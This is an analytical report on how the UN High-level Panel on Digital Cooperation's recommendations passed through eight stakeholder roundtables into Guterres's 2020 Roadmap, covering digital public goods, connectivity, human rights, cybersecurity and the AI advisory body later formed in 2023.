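# The roundtables and champions behind the UN Roadmap for Digital Cooperation

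## How the Panel's report led to eight roundtables, June to December 2019

In July 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres brought together 20 people from government, business, academia and civil society as the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel). He asked them how governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates, co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, chaired the Panel. It submitted its report, "The Age of Digital Interdependence", on 10 June 2019. The UN then set up eight online discussion groups, called roundtables, to work out what to do with the report's recommendations. Guterres drew on their advice for his plan, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation (the Roadmap), which he presented on 11 June 2020.

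### What the Panel recommended

The members served in a personal capacity, though three were serving ministers, from Botswana, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Others included Vinton Cerf of Google, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, and the French economist Jean Tirole. According to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the members met in person in New York, Geneva and Helsinki and received more than 100 contributions through an open call. In their executive summary, they acknowledged that not every recommendation had unanimous support, but they endorsed the report as a whole. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual forum for discussing internet policy, reproduced the summary on its page *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019).

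The report contains eleven recommendations in five sets. The first set, on an inclusive digital economy, calls for affordable internet access for every adult by 2030 (1A), a platform for sharing "digital public goods" such as open data and software (1B), and policies and metrics for including women and marginalised groups (1C and 1D). Recommendation 2 proposes regional and global help desks to advise governments and others on digital issues. The third set asks for a UN-wide review of how human rights standards apply to new technologies (3A), for social media companies to work with governments and rights experts on violations (3B), and for artificial intelligence whose decisions people can explain and answer for, with no life-and-death decisions left to machines (3C). Recommendation 4 proposes a "Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security". In the last set, on how to organise digital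 cooperation, the Panel asked Guterres to consult on new mechanisms, starting from three models it had sketched (5A), and supported an adaptable approach to regulation involving all these parties (5B).

### The replies

The Panel could only make recommendations, and it had finished its work, so the follow-up fell to the office of Fabrizio Hochschild (the Special Adviser's office). Hochschild was an Under-Secretary-General and the Special Adviser on preparations for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020. The follow-up fitted his anniversary role because the Panel had suggested marking the anniversary with a global commitment on digital cooperation.

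Hochschild's team e-mailed more than 400 organisations and other interested parties to ask how they wanted to take the recommendations forward. It also briefed blocs of states, including the G77 group of developing countries, the African states and the small island states, and worked with a "Group of Friends" that Mexico, Singapore and Finland had formed. The team described this outreach and the answers it got in the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation: Feedback Summary*. The undated summary refers to the IGF's November 2019 meeting in Berlin as still to come, so it dates from that autumn or a little earlier.

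UN documents give different figures for how many replied. The Feedback Summary reports written comments from "more than eighty entities", while the UN's participant list of April 2020 gives "almost 100". The figure is "more than 100" on the UN web page *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, in the Roadmap's formal text of 29 May 2020 (*Road map for digital cooperation*), and in its illustrated edition of June 2020 (*Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*).

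Late replies may explain part of the increase but not the whole sequence, because the lower figure of "almost 100" came after the web page. That page was already up by 31 March 2020, when McCullough reposted its text in *Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The UN was probably also counting different things. The earliest figure covers written feedback, while the Roadmap's includes offers to lead or join a discussion. On any of these counts, most of those the UN approached did not answer.

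Those who responded were mostly positive. Hochschild's team found them particularly enthusiastic about wider internet access, which governments were already pursuing, and found little controversy over inclusion or capacity-building, meaning training and advice for countries short of digital expertise. The UK Government, for example, backed affordable access and digital equality for women and supported further work on digital public goods. Even on these topics, countries disagreed about the UN's mechanism for transferring technology, which developing countries wanted to use and developed countries avoided.

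The help desks were less popular than the Feedback Summary suggests. The team classed them among the less controversial ideas, but *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) reports that most respondents to the European consultation doubted the need for a new network of them. The US Council for International Business (USCIB, 2019) told Hochschild in a letter of 12 September that the help desks sounded redundant because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, already had regional offices.

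The serious resistance was to recommendation 4, on trust and security, and recommendations 5A and 5B, on the architecture of cooperation. Hochschild's team attributed it to unnamed "larger countries", whose views differed from those of developing countries. Some objectors feared that an international system would damage the internet's free-market character. Others worried that global standards for online content would help states that wanted more control and censorship. Governments also disagreed over whether a state should monitor content at all.

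The description "larger countries" is too narrow for recommendation 4, because Carvell found that a majority of the European governments that answered also declined to support a new international instrument. Their main reason was that it would duplicate existing efforts. Two UN groups were already working on how states should behave in cyberspace, and many European governments had signed up to voluntary commitments such as the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. A government could object to another document for this reason and still care a good deal about security. The same respondents wanted changes to the architecture, provided that they built on the IGF.

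Many smaller states told the UN that they wanted the governance recommendations carried out thoroughly, but they hesitated to engage with the major powers. If one large power strongly opposed an idea, many of them would not push back, even alongside many other small states, because of the energy and resources it would take. Hochschild's team suggested that this might reflect a degree of "multilateralism fatigue" in a time of geopolitical division, and noted a call for more use of regional cooperation in the Global South. This is the team's own interpretation, and the team named no state and quoted no reply, but it means that a count of governments in favour would have overstated how hard they would fight for these contested proposals.

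### Choosing champions and key constituents

Hochschild's team then merged the eleven recommendations into eight topics and organized the respondents into working groups. Champions would lead each group and coordinate its work. The other members, called key constituents, would contribute expertise and widen the range of regions and sectors represented.

The plan in the Feedback Summary was for three champions per recommendation, one of them a "UN lead", with governments, industry, civil society and academia mixed among the rest. They would work with 10 to 20 key constituents from different parts of the world. The champions were to hold their first online meetings in December 2019, with three goals:

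- to agree on a realistic outcome by the General Assembly's 75th session, in autumn 2020;
- to agree on milestones and indicators for the year;
- to identify people or organisations still missing from the conversation.

The results would then feed into the Roadmap.

According to the UN's web page, the champions came from organisations that had volunteered. The criteria were experience, engagement with the Panel in 2019, and diversity of geography and sector. None of the published accounts explains how the office weighed these criteria. At an IGF session in Berlin on 26 November 2019, representatives of France and the United Kingdom asked for more information on the appointments, as Digital Watch noted in *Internet governance and digital cooperation*. For the architecture group, at least, Hochschild himself selected Germany and the United Arab Emirates, according to the IGF's session report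 (2019).

The criterion of engagement with the Panel favoured those already close to it. Norway and the United Arab Emirates had ministers on the Panel, Estonia had a former foreign minister on it, and Finland had hosted its last meeting. All four governments became champions. The champions had a few months to produce advice, so it was reasonable to ask for experience of the Panel's work, but this was in some tension with the aim of bringing in new voices.

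### Who was in the eight groups

By June 2020 the groups differed from the plan. The table is based on the annex to the illustrated edition of the Roadmap, which names every member, while the formal General Assembly text has only a footnote directing readers to the UN website. The last column counts the entries under "key constituents".

| Roundtable | Recommendation | Champions | Key constituents |
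|---|---|---|---|
| Global connectivity | 1A | Uganda; ITU; UNICEF | 33 |
| Digital public goods | 1B | Norway; Sierra Leone; iSPIRT; UNICEF; UN Global Pulse | 31 |
| Digital inclusion and data | 1C/D | Mexico; UN Women | 27 |
| Digital help desks | 2 | ITU; UN Development Programme | 20 |
| Digital human rights | 3A/B | Republic of Korea; European Union; Access Now; Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | 34 |
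| Artificial intelligence | 3C | Finland; France; Future of Life Institute; UN Global Pulse; UNESCO; Special Adviser's office | 47 |
| Digital trust and security | 4 | Estonia; Netherlands; Uruguay; Microsoft; UN Office for Disarmament Affairs; Special Adviser's office | 32 |
| Digital cooperation architecture | 5A/B | Germany; United Arab Emirates; Special Adviser's office | 35 |

Only the connectivity and architecture groups had the planned three champions; the others had between two and six. Only the help desk group stayed within the limit of 20 key constituents. The AI group had more than twice that number, even without counting UNESCO, which is listed as both a champion and a constituent. Across the eight groups, the plan implied 24 champions and at most 160 key constituents, but the annex lists 31 and 259. Some growth was intended, since the champions' third goal was to find people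 who were missing. It is unclear whether a group of 50 could still do the practical work the team had in mind for a group of 15.

These are places, not separate organisations, because many members sat in several groups. A UN task force on digital finance was in all eight groups and the ITU was in seven. The World Bank and the European Union were each in six, and Microsoft and Switzerland were each in five.

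Governments held 12 of the 31 champion places, although Digital Watch describes the champions as national governments. UN bodies held 14. The remaining five went to the European Union, Microsoft, the Indian software group iSPIRT, the digital rights organisation Access Now and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Every group had a UN lead, as the plan required. The promised mix of sectors was only partly achieved, as two UN agencies ran the help desk group alone and no university was a champion.

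The Special Adviser's office, which coordinated the whole exercise, also helped lead three of the groups as a champion. Two of them, trust and security and architecture, had the recommendations that met the most resistance. The office's presence may have helped hold a divided group together, but it also makes the members' advice harder to separate from the views of the office that had asked for it.

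Half of the 12 champion governments were European. The key constituents came from a wider range of countries, and some states attended on behalf of a bloc, with Malawi representing the least developed countries, Paraguay the landlocked developing countries, and Belize the small island states. This allowed a bloc's members to be represented without each sending an expert, although one delegate can hardly convey the differences among several dozen governments.

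The governments of the United States, China and India are not on any of the eight lists, though companies and institutes from all three countries are. Facebook was in four groups, and Google and Verizon were in the human rights group. Alibaba was in the connectivity group, and Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were in the AI group. Russia's government was a key constituent in the groups on help desks and on trust and security.

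The United States and China may have been absent because they declined an invitation, ignored the request for feedback, or preferred to deal with the Secretary-General directly. The UN contacted all member states, so it did not overlook them. Neither government contributed to the IGF's separate 2019 consultation on recommendation 5, nor did Russia's, although the governments of Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom did. Agreement in a roundtable could not commit the two states with the largest technology industries, and a company's participation did not amount to its government's consent.

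The membership list is good evidence of who had access to the discussion but poor evidence of who shaped the result, because the annex doesn't record attendance or distinguish a member who drafted a group's advice from one who joined a single call. Joining also didn't imply agreement. USCIB became a key constituent on architecture even though its September letter had rejected the Panel's use of the term "digital public goods" and argued that the time was "not ripe" for international agreements on values and principles.

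Guterres had final say over the text. According to the Roadmap, his staff "carefully considered" the groups' contributions, but they were free to leave them out. Membership in a group did not guarantee a continuing role either. In the later *IGF Civil Society Joint Statement Digital Cooperation*, published by Access Now, which had itself been a champion, civil society groups at the IGF asked Hochschild's office to convene all the champions and key constituents to "reinvigorate discussions" on human rights, connectivity and security.

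## Six roundtables and what the Roadmap took from them, December 2019 to 2026

The eight roundtables planned their first meetings for December 2019, which left them less than six months to influence the Roadmap's text. Six of them dealt with connectivity, digital public goods, inclusion and data, help desks, human rights, and trust and security. In most of these areas, Guterres backed projects that the champions were already running or preparing, and he softened the recommendations that had met resistance in 2019. It is much harder to show that the meetings themselves changed his plans.

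### Evidence of influence

In the United Nations text, Guterres thanked the roundtables for "invaluable advice" and wrote that they had contributed to his proposed actions. He credited only one specific proposal to a roundtable, a fundraising strategy for the IGF, which falls under the architecture group's subject rather than the six areas covered here.

Two participants published accounts of their groups' meetings. In *New U.N. roadmap on tech only useful if we drive digital cooperation* (2020), Access Now, a champion, describes the human rights group, which met several times from December 2019. *Digital Public Goods Roundtable Update* (Harris, 2020) covers a single meeting on digital public goods in September 2020. Both appeared after the Roadmap, and neither sets out the advice a group had sent to Guterres beforehand. No comparable account has surfaced for the other four groups.

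The roundtable members and Guterres's staff were working from the same Panel recommendations, so a resemblance between a group's subject and the Roadmap is only limited evidence of the group's influence. Departures from those recommendations are more informative, though the objections of 2019, the plans of UN agencies or the pandemic could also have caused them.

### The pandemic

The Panel finished its work before COVID-19 appeared, but a year later Guterres began the Roadmap's introduction with the disease. He returned to the pandemic in almost every area the Roadmap covered. People without internet access could not work or study from home, contact-tracing apps raised questions about privacy, and criminals were exploiting the crisis. In one week of April 2020, a single e-mail provider reported more than 18 million malware and phishing messages a day related to the disease.

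The pandemic made action more urgent but changed few of the proposals. Guterres did add a promise to speed up discussions on connectivity in emergency planning and aid, and he encouraged governments to use digital public goods in their response to the virus.

The effect on the meetings is less clear. The plan had been to meet online from the start, so lockdowns did not force the groups to change format. But lockdowns may well have left health ministries, aid agencies and companies with less time to take part. The June launch also took place online, as a series of discussions on the eight areas.

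### Digital public goods

The Panel had recommended that a broad alliance, including the UN, create a platform for sharing digital public goods, recruiting talent and pooling data sets. Work on the idea had begun before the Panel reported. In IGF's *How Do We Strengthen Digital Cooperation?* (2018), the transcript of a session about the Panel's work, a speaker announced that UNICEF Ventures, a unit of the UN children's agency, would lead a prototype. The aim was to identify existing digital public goods and later attract more investment in them. The speaker relied heavily on the Panel's work to define the term, and invited anyone in the audience who wanted to join to contact the Panel.

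That effort became the Digital Public Goods Alliance (the Alliance), founded by Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and iSPIRT, four of the roundtable's five champions. *The time is now for digital public goods*, a Norwegian opinion piece in Devex, dates the founding to 2019, as does the Alliance's description of itself in Policy Commons' *Digital Public Goods Alliance*. Norway's government told the UN in 2021, in *Digital transformation in the age of Covid-19*, that Norway and its partners had set up the Alliance following the Panel's recommendation.

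According to these accounts, the Alliance launched between June and December 2019. The champions were due to hold their first meeting in December, so the Alliance very probably predates the roundtable, although it could have launched that same month. The prototype certainly predates the roundtable, by about a year.

In the Roadmap, Guterres called the Alliance the most significant of several emerging platforms. He welcomed its formation and asked it to keep working with similar initiatives. He described the Global Data Access Framework, a project to build the technical means for sharing data, as complementing the Alliance. UN Global Pulse, the roundtable's fifth champion, helped lead that project, so every champion in the group had a project of its own in the Roadmap.

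The Roadmap's endorsement of the champions' work is well documented, but there is no record that the discussion persuaded anyone to endorse it. UNICEF could have brought the Alliance to Guterres's attention without a roundtable, and the Alliance was an obvious answer to the Panel's request. No document connects any of the group's key constituents to the final wording.

The Roadmap's most lasting contribution in this area was probably Guterres's definition of digital public goods as open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that respect privacy and other applicable laws and do no harm. The Alliance turned this definition into the Digital Public Goods Standard, a test for individual products. One part of the standard requires developers to comply with privacy and other laws, and another requires them to anticipate and prevent harm (Digital Public Goods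 Alliance, 2025). The Alliance's founders may also have influenced the definition, because they were advising on the Roadmap while it was being written.

The meeting that Harris described took place on 11 September 2020, three months after the Roadmap's launch. Harris was the chief operating officer of the Alliance's secretariat. The Secretary-General's office had organised the meeting to discuss carrying out the recommendation, and the Alliance used it to report on its own progress:

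- UNICEF and Norway were running an interim secretariat, and the four founders planned to have a formal governance structure by the end of 2021.
- The first version of the standard was nearly finished.
- An expert group on early reading had approved eight products, while another had found 30 climate projects to review.
- Jordan had become the first "pathfinder country", a state that agrees to take the lead in using digital public goods. Ghana and Niger were considering it.

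By this stage at least, the roundtable was partly an audience for a project its champions controlled. The Alliance ended its presentation by inviting the other participants to collaborate.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance is still active. A speaker in IGF's *High Level Session 2 Digital Public Goods Open Source Policy* (2025) estimated that countries were using about 200 digital public goods, in areas such as health care, food security and crisis response. More than a hundred representatives of member organisations attended the Alliance's fourth annual meeting, held in Brasília in November 2025 (Harris and Matos, 2025, *Reflections from the 2025 Annual Members Meeting in Brasília*). In 2026 the Alliance announced that Kenya had joined. The ODI, a data non-profit co-founded by Tim Berners-Lee, has also joined and is helping to set criteria for digital public goods in AI.

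The Digital Public Goods Alliance has a collection of eight climate tools, including CAD Trust, which brings together data from twelve carbon credit registries. Bhutan uses CAD Trust to present its national registry to the public.

The main weakness of digital public goods is funding. Many depend on small teams funded by grants, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Sustainability Report* notes that governments often use the software without helping to maintain it. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, member states promised more investment in digital public goods, but the organisers of a session at the IGF (2025) pointed out that large cuts to development aid had followed. Guterres had acknowledged in 2020 that after finding a suitable product, governments would still need support and money to use it widely.

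### Connectivity

The Panel's 2030 goal of affordable access for every adult also covered digital financial and health services. In the Roadmap, Guterres extended the goal to "every person" and added that access should be safe. The UN itself committed only to supporting efforts to define a basic level of connectivity and an affordable price, bringing investors together to consider a financing platform, and encouraging regulation suited to small internet providers.

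Definitions mattered because without an agreed minimum, nobody could estimate what universal access would cost or judge whether a country had reached it. Under one existing benchmark, the internet is affordable if a gigabyte of mobile data costs no more than 2% of average monthly income. In 19 of the least developed countries, five gigabytes of fixed broadband cost more than 20% of monthly national income per person. Coverage was a smaller problem than price and skills. Governments reported that 93% of the world's people lived within reach of mobile broadband or internet services, but only 53.6% used the internet, which left about 3.6 billion offline. By one estimate, universal, affordable access in Africa alone would cost up to $100 billion.

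Guterres also promised to promote Giga, a programme to connect every school in the world to the internet. Its founders, UNICEF and the ITU, were two of the connectivity group's three champions. They launched it in late 2019, according to O'Riordan's *Giga* (2021), so the roundtable is unlikely to have been its source. The Panel may have influenced it more, since IT-Online said Giga was anchored in the Panel's findings.

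By August 2021, O'Riordan reported, Giga had raised more than $22 million and mapped over 920,000 schools in 40 countries. The maps show governments and donors which schools lack connections, but someone still has to pay to connect them. Giga was still working on that problem in January 2026, when it held a three-day exchange on financing. Irene Kaggwa, the ITU's programme manager, opened it by asking who was paying for connectivity and through which mechanisms. Guterres had wanted his group of investors to work on much the same question.

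A second effort, Partner2Connect, began after the Roadmap. In late 2021 the ITU was setting it up as a coalition to collect pledges of money and other support for connectivity. The organisers were still drafting the framework for those pledges when they presented it in IGF's *Partner2Connect Digital Coalition* (2021).

About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to ITU figures cited in *Giga Knowledge Spark* (2025), a brief the Swiss think tank foraus produced with Giga. That is a large improvement on 3.6 billion, but it is unknown how much the UN's efforts contributed. Reaching everyone by 2030 would require much faster progress.

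### Inclusion and data

The Panel wanted institutions such as the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to report on digital inclusion every year, using an agreed set of measures and separate data for women and men. The full recommendation, reproduced in EuroDIG's *Recommendations*, also encouraged development banks to consider digital inclusion when approving and evaluating projects, which would have given the measures some influence over funding.

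In the Roadmap, Guterres kept the idea of measurement but made it looser. He proposed annual scorecards without naming an institution to publish them, and asked donors to consider paying for the data. The proposed actions do not mention the banks' approval of projects. He also promised an informal coalition of "like-minded" governments, companies and civil society groups, an online list of existing inclusion programmes, and help with national action plans from the UN's senior representatives in each country.

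The figures in the United Nations illustrated edition show why the Panel had called the measures urgent. Between 2013 and 2019 the gap between men's and women's internet use grew from 11% to 17% worldwide, and from about 30% to 43% in the least developed countries. (The percentages express the gap relative to the share of men online.)

Guterres praised a planned coalition on technology and gender equality, which Mexico and UN Women, the roundtable's two champions, were to launch with France in 2021. He did not say whether the coalition had come out of the roundtable's discussions. It is unclear whether the annual scorecards ever appeared.

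### Help desks

In the Roadmap, Guterres called the Panel's regional and global help desks "one potential solution" and proposed something different, in three parts:

- The ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) would expand a survey of existing training and advice programmes, which they had begun after the Panel's report, to include an assessment of what countries needed.
- A broad network of organisations would coordinate training and advice. It could also act as a clearing house, directing requests to suitable providers.
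- The ITU and UNDP would lead a new joint facility for developing digital skills and institutions.

The clearing house is the closest of these to the original idea of a help desk. It passes a government's question to an organisation that can answer it, whereas a help desk would answer the question itself. Referring questions made better use of existing programmes and partly addressed the concerns in EuroDIG's *Conclusions stakeholder consultation*, where European respondents warned in 2019 about duplication and the resources help desks would need.

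Those objections came before the roundtable met, so they could explain the change on their own. The ITU and UNDP were also the group's only champions, and Guterres gave them both the survey and the facility. The two organizations may have convinced the key constituents that this was the best approach, or simply continued work they had already started, and the available evidence fits either explanation.

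The two agencies still work together on related projects. With funding from the European Commission, they lead the Open Source Ecosystem Enabler, which helps governments in the Global South adopt open-source technology. The Digital Public Goods Alliance describes Kenya's government open-source office as one of its main examples. The Enabler is separate from the joint facility, so it isn't evidence that the facility succeeded.

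### Human rights

The Panel had wanted its UN-wide human rights review to take submissions from governments, companies, civil society and the public. In the Roadmap, Guterres replaced the review with a task for the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), one of the group's champions. OHCHR would write guidance for the whole UN system on human rights due diligence, which means checking whether a technology could harm people's rights and acting on the findings. The review would have covered what the law requires of everyone, while the guidance had the narrower, more practical purpose of helping UN bodies examine the technology they used themselves. For social media, Guterres asked technology leaders to acknowledge the importance of privacy and other rights and to take specific steps within their own companies.

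Access Now said it had gone into the roundtable wanting more women and more organisations from the Global South among the key constituents. It also wanted to strengthen existing bodies such as the UN Human Rights Council instead of duplicating them, and it asked for attention to internet shutdowns, digital identity systems and cybersecurity.

Several of these points have parallels in the Roadmap. Guterres wrote that UN human rights bodies consider blanket internet shutdowns a violation of international law, and he gave digital identity its own section. The UN's short summary, *Digital Human Rights*, lists both subjects among its next steps. Of the six areas, this one has the best case for a roundtable's influence, because a champion's stated priorities match the text on specific subjects.

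Even so, the match is not proof. Access Now was listing its own priorities, which the group may not have adopted, and it did not claim credit for the passages. On shutdowns, Guterres was reporting a view that UN human rights bodies already held. He also drew on his separate call to action for human rights.

OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) examines how the use of AI by states and companies affects privacy, which fits closely with what the Panel had asked for. This overlap could easily be mistaken for the roundtables' influence. The Human Rights Council commissioned the report in resolution 42/15, which a UN General Assembly document dates to 26 September 2019, more than two months before the roundtables were due to begin.

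The due diligence guidance took four years, and some agencies started their own work in the meantime. By 2023 the UN refugee agency was preparing a formal policy on due diligence for the technology it used, according to Digital Watch's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023). The UN's Executive Committee adopted the system-wide guidance in May 2024, as OHCHR reported in a joint paper with the African Union and the European Union. Of the Roadmap's actions in these six areas, this one led most clearly from a named task to a finished document.

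OHCHR has since begun advising governments and others on technology and human rights at their request. It offered this service in 2025 and planned to expand it in 2026, but the UN's *Objective 3.2* lists fundraising among the next steps.

### Trust and security

The Panel's proposed Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security was supposed to set out a shared vision, describe what makes the digital world stable, strengthen existing norms for responsible use of technology, and suggest priorities for action.

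The Roadmap turned this into a general statement on digital trust and security that all member states "could" endorse, with companies and civil society groups able to add their support later. Guterres argued that a universal document would involve developing countries and draw more attention to the subject. He did not propose a text or a deadline, and the UN Secretariat would keep exploring with governments "whether and how" to proceed with the statement.

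Guterres also left the norms to the two UN groups already working on them, and specified that the statement should not duplicate their work. Duplication had been the European governments' main objection in 2019, and their opposition is enough to explain the weaker proposal. The roundtable may have given him the same advice, especially since Estonia and the Netherlands were among its champions, but no published record shows that it did. He praised several voluntary efforts, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, both started by the Dutch government, but noted that such efforts did not yet reach large parts of the world.

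The proposed statement seems to have gone no further, but separate negotiations among states produced more. UNIDIR's *Unpacking the UN OEWG on ICT in the Context of International Security* (2026) describes a new UN working group on the security of information and communication technology, which ran from 2021 to 2025. By July 2025 the group had created a directory of official contacts, with more than 120 participating states, and eight measures to build confidence between governments. Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C5* reported these results from a meeting where two of the roundtable's former champions, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and Microsoft, spoke. The working group was then finishing the arrangements for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, through which states will continue to negotiate on cybersecurity.

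## The AI roundtable and the advisory body it recommended, December 2019 to 2026

Guterres made a firmer promise on artificial intelligence (AI) than on trust and security. He wrote in the Roadmap that he intended to set up an advisory body on global AI cooperation, and one of the AI roundtable's champions later said the champions had recommended it. No other participant has claimed credit for a Roadmap proposal so directly. The body did not exist until October 2023, and by then its design had changed.

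### Recommendation 3C and the first replies

In recommendation 3C, the Panel said that people should be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems, that humans should be accountable for using them, and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. It wanted audits and certification schemes to check whether AI systems meet engineering and ethical standards, which governments, companies and other groups would develop together. It also wanted more cooperation on applying principles such as transparency and non-bias in different social settings.

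Audits and certification were probably the hardest part to put into practice. The recommendation did not specify who would carry out an audit, what standard they would use or what would happen to a system that failed. Applying the rule on life-and-death decisions to weapons would require an agreement among governments, some of which were developing weapons with a degree of autonomy.

In the United Nations summary of the 2019 written feedback, Hochschild's team reported general agreement that AI should be ethical and centred on people. One passage lists fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability as necessary principles. Microsoft had already published almost the same list for its own AI work, so the passage probably came from Microsoft, which became a key constituent. Other respondents suggested exploratory talks on intellectual property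 and AI. Some worried about "ethics dumping", in which developers test risky technology on marginalised people or in poorer countries. The summary, which the team called non-exhaustive, does not mention audits or certification under AI.

Respondents wanted "some degree of human involvement in the use of force" by lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. This is weaker than the Panel had asked for, because a commander who approves a list of targets in the morning is involved to some degree, even if a machine decides that afternoon when to fire. Respondents also suggested principles to define human involvement, and protocols or technical safeguards to stop autonomous systems from escalating a conflict by accident.

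Respondents said the people influencing AI regulation came mostly from rich countries with plenty of data, although the Global South had "the most to gain and the most to lose". They also thought the Global South was clearly underrepresented in the debate on autonomous weapons. They proposed bringing policymakers from developing countries into the discussion and helping countries write AI policies suited to local conditions.

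The number of people who held these views is unclear. In the United Nations text of the Roadmap, Guterres wrote that the AI recommendation had "elicited hundreds of responses", but that "more than 100" respondents had commented on the Panel's whole report. His staff may have reached the higher figure by counting individual comments or including reactions from outside the written consultation.

### The group and its meetings

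The AI group met on 16 December 2019. Its champions were then the governments of Finland and France, the Future of Life Institute, the Special Adviser's office, and UN Global Pulse, which promotes the use of data and AI within the UN. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had joined them by June 2020. UNESCO may have started as a key constituent, which would explain why the annex lists it as both a key constituent and a champion.

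No minutes of the December meeting have surfaced, and it is unclear whether the full group met again before Guterres published the Roadmap. The best description of the group's task comes from ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and international security, which announced that the UN had invited it to be a key constituent. It said the roundtables were to advise on the "status and feasibility" of the recommendations in time for the Roadmap, which Guterres planned to present in spring 2020. On this description, members were supposed to judge which ideas could move forward, not write the standards for an AI audit in a few months.

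The other constituents included OpenAI and DeepMind, both already leading AI laboratories, and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. They also included Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. No known public record shows what any of these five said in the group.

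This is hard to work out from the Roadmap's text. The Institute and the Cambridge centre were best known for their concern about the most extreme risks from technology, but Guterres did not discuss AI escaping human control or threatening humanity's survival. His examples of harm were autonomous weapons, "deepfakes" used to influence public opinion, and technologies such as facial recognition that could worsen discrimination. Either the two organisations focused on other subjects in the roundtable, or their concerns did not reach the final text.

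The group had the expertise to deal with recommendation 3C. Its constituents included the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and two bodies that write technical standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The group was less well equipped to represent developing countries. Both champion governments were European, and the nine constituent governments included Brazil, Ghana and Malaysia but no least developed country. Makerere University in Uganda, the Wadhwani Institute for AI in India and Ghana's data protection commission added a few more constituents from the Global South.

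### From the roundtable to the Roadmap

Guterres identified three problems with international work on AI:

- **Representation.** Developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent forums, or poorly represented in them, although they could benefit greatly from AI.
- **Coordination.** There were more than 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles, written by organisations, countries and international groups. No common platform brought them together, and outsiders had no easy way to find out about them or join in.
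- **Public-sector capacity.** Governments needed more expertise to discuss AI, oversee its use and apply it to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

To address all three, he proposed a multi-stakeholder advisory body to guide him and the international community on AI that is "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable and promotes peace". Its members would be states, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. It could also share good practices and publicise the work of other UN agencies.

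Such a body could plausibly help with representation, by giving seats to countries that had none elsewhere, and with coordination, by bringing together those behind the competing principles. It seems less likely that it would have built expertise inside a ministry, since that takes training, staff and money, and Guterres attached no budget to the proposal.

According to the Future of Life Institute's web page *Global AI governance at the UN*, the Institute and its five fellow champions recommended the body in order to build global capacity in AI, address the lack of representation in global discussions, and use AI to support the Sustainable Development Goals. These aims overlap heavily with Guterres's three problems, although the Institute leaves out coordination. Both texts contain the phrase "lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions".

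The shared wording proves little. Guterres's staff may have taken the phrase from the champions' advice, or the Institute may have taken it from the Roadmap years later, since its page mentions the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The claim is still credible, because Recommendation 3C did not ask for an advisory body. Someone must have added the idea between June 2019 and May 2020, while the roundtable was working on this subject. But the Special Adviser's office was also a champion, so the proposal could have started there, with Guterres's own staff, and won the other champions' support afterwards.

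The Panel's own requests were less successful. It had asked for audits and certification to check AI systems against agreed standards. In the Roadmap, Guterres wrote only that the advisory body "could" be a place to "exchange views" on standardisation and compliance efforts, with due regard for "existing mandates and institutions". His plan included no inspection or certification. It also left out the Panel's demand that people be able to explain an AI system's decisions and answer for them, unless "trustworthy" is meant to cover it.

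The reference to existing mandates suggests one reason for the change. ISO, IEEE and the ITU, which all set technical standards, were in the group and had an interest in keeping the UN from creating a rival, though there is no evidence that any of them objected. Most of the 160 sets of principles were also far too general for an auditor to use. Someone would first have had to turn a word like "fairness" into a test that a system could pass or fail.

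Guterres quoted the Panel's sentence on life-and-death decisions and wrote that it matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but he proposed no new action on it. Member states were already discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The Panel's sentence also covered more than weapons. It would apply, for example, to software that decided which patients received intensive care, and the Roadmap contains no action on such cases.

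### When the Institute became a champion

In a February 2026 paper, the Institute says it became a champion in 2021, but UN documents list it as one from December 2019. The earlier date means that the Institute was advising while Guterres's staff were still writing the plan, whereas the later date would mean that the UN chose it to help carry out a finished plan.

No record of a second designation has surfaced, and the Future of Life Institute's web page is evidence against one. It describes a single invitation, to "co-champion the AI initiative within the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation", and names the same fellow champions as the Roadmap's June 2020 annex, including the Special Adviser's office. The 2021 date is most likely a mistake, or else it refers to work that the champions continued after the Roadmap came out.

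The Future of Life Institute stayed involved with the UN, organising an online consultation for the Global Digital Compact with 41 people from 25 companies, non-profits, academic bodies and international organisations. *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence* presents the results and includes sections on explainability and accountability, two parts of recommendation 3C that were less prominent in the Roadmap. It also proposes commitments for regulators, independent third parties and AI developers. In its own feedback, the Institute asked the UN to pay attention to identifying and reducing risks, sharing technology and its benefits, and the loyalty of AI systems.

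### The advisory body of 2023

Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI advisory body) in October 2023, forty months after he presented the Roadmap. The UN has not published a full explanation for the delay. It was probably due in part to a long vacancy in the new post of Technology Envoy, whose holder was the obvious person to organise the body. The pandemic may also have contributed.

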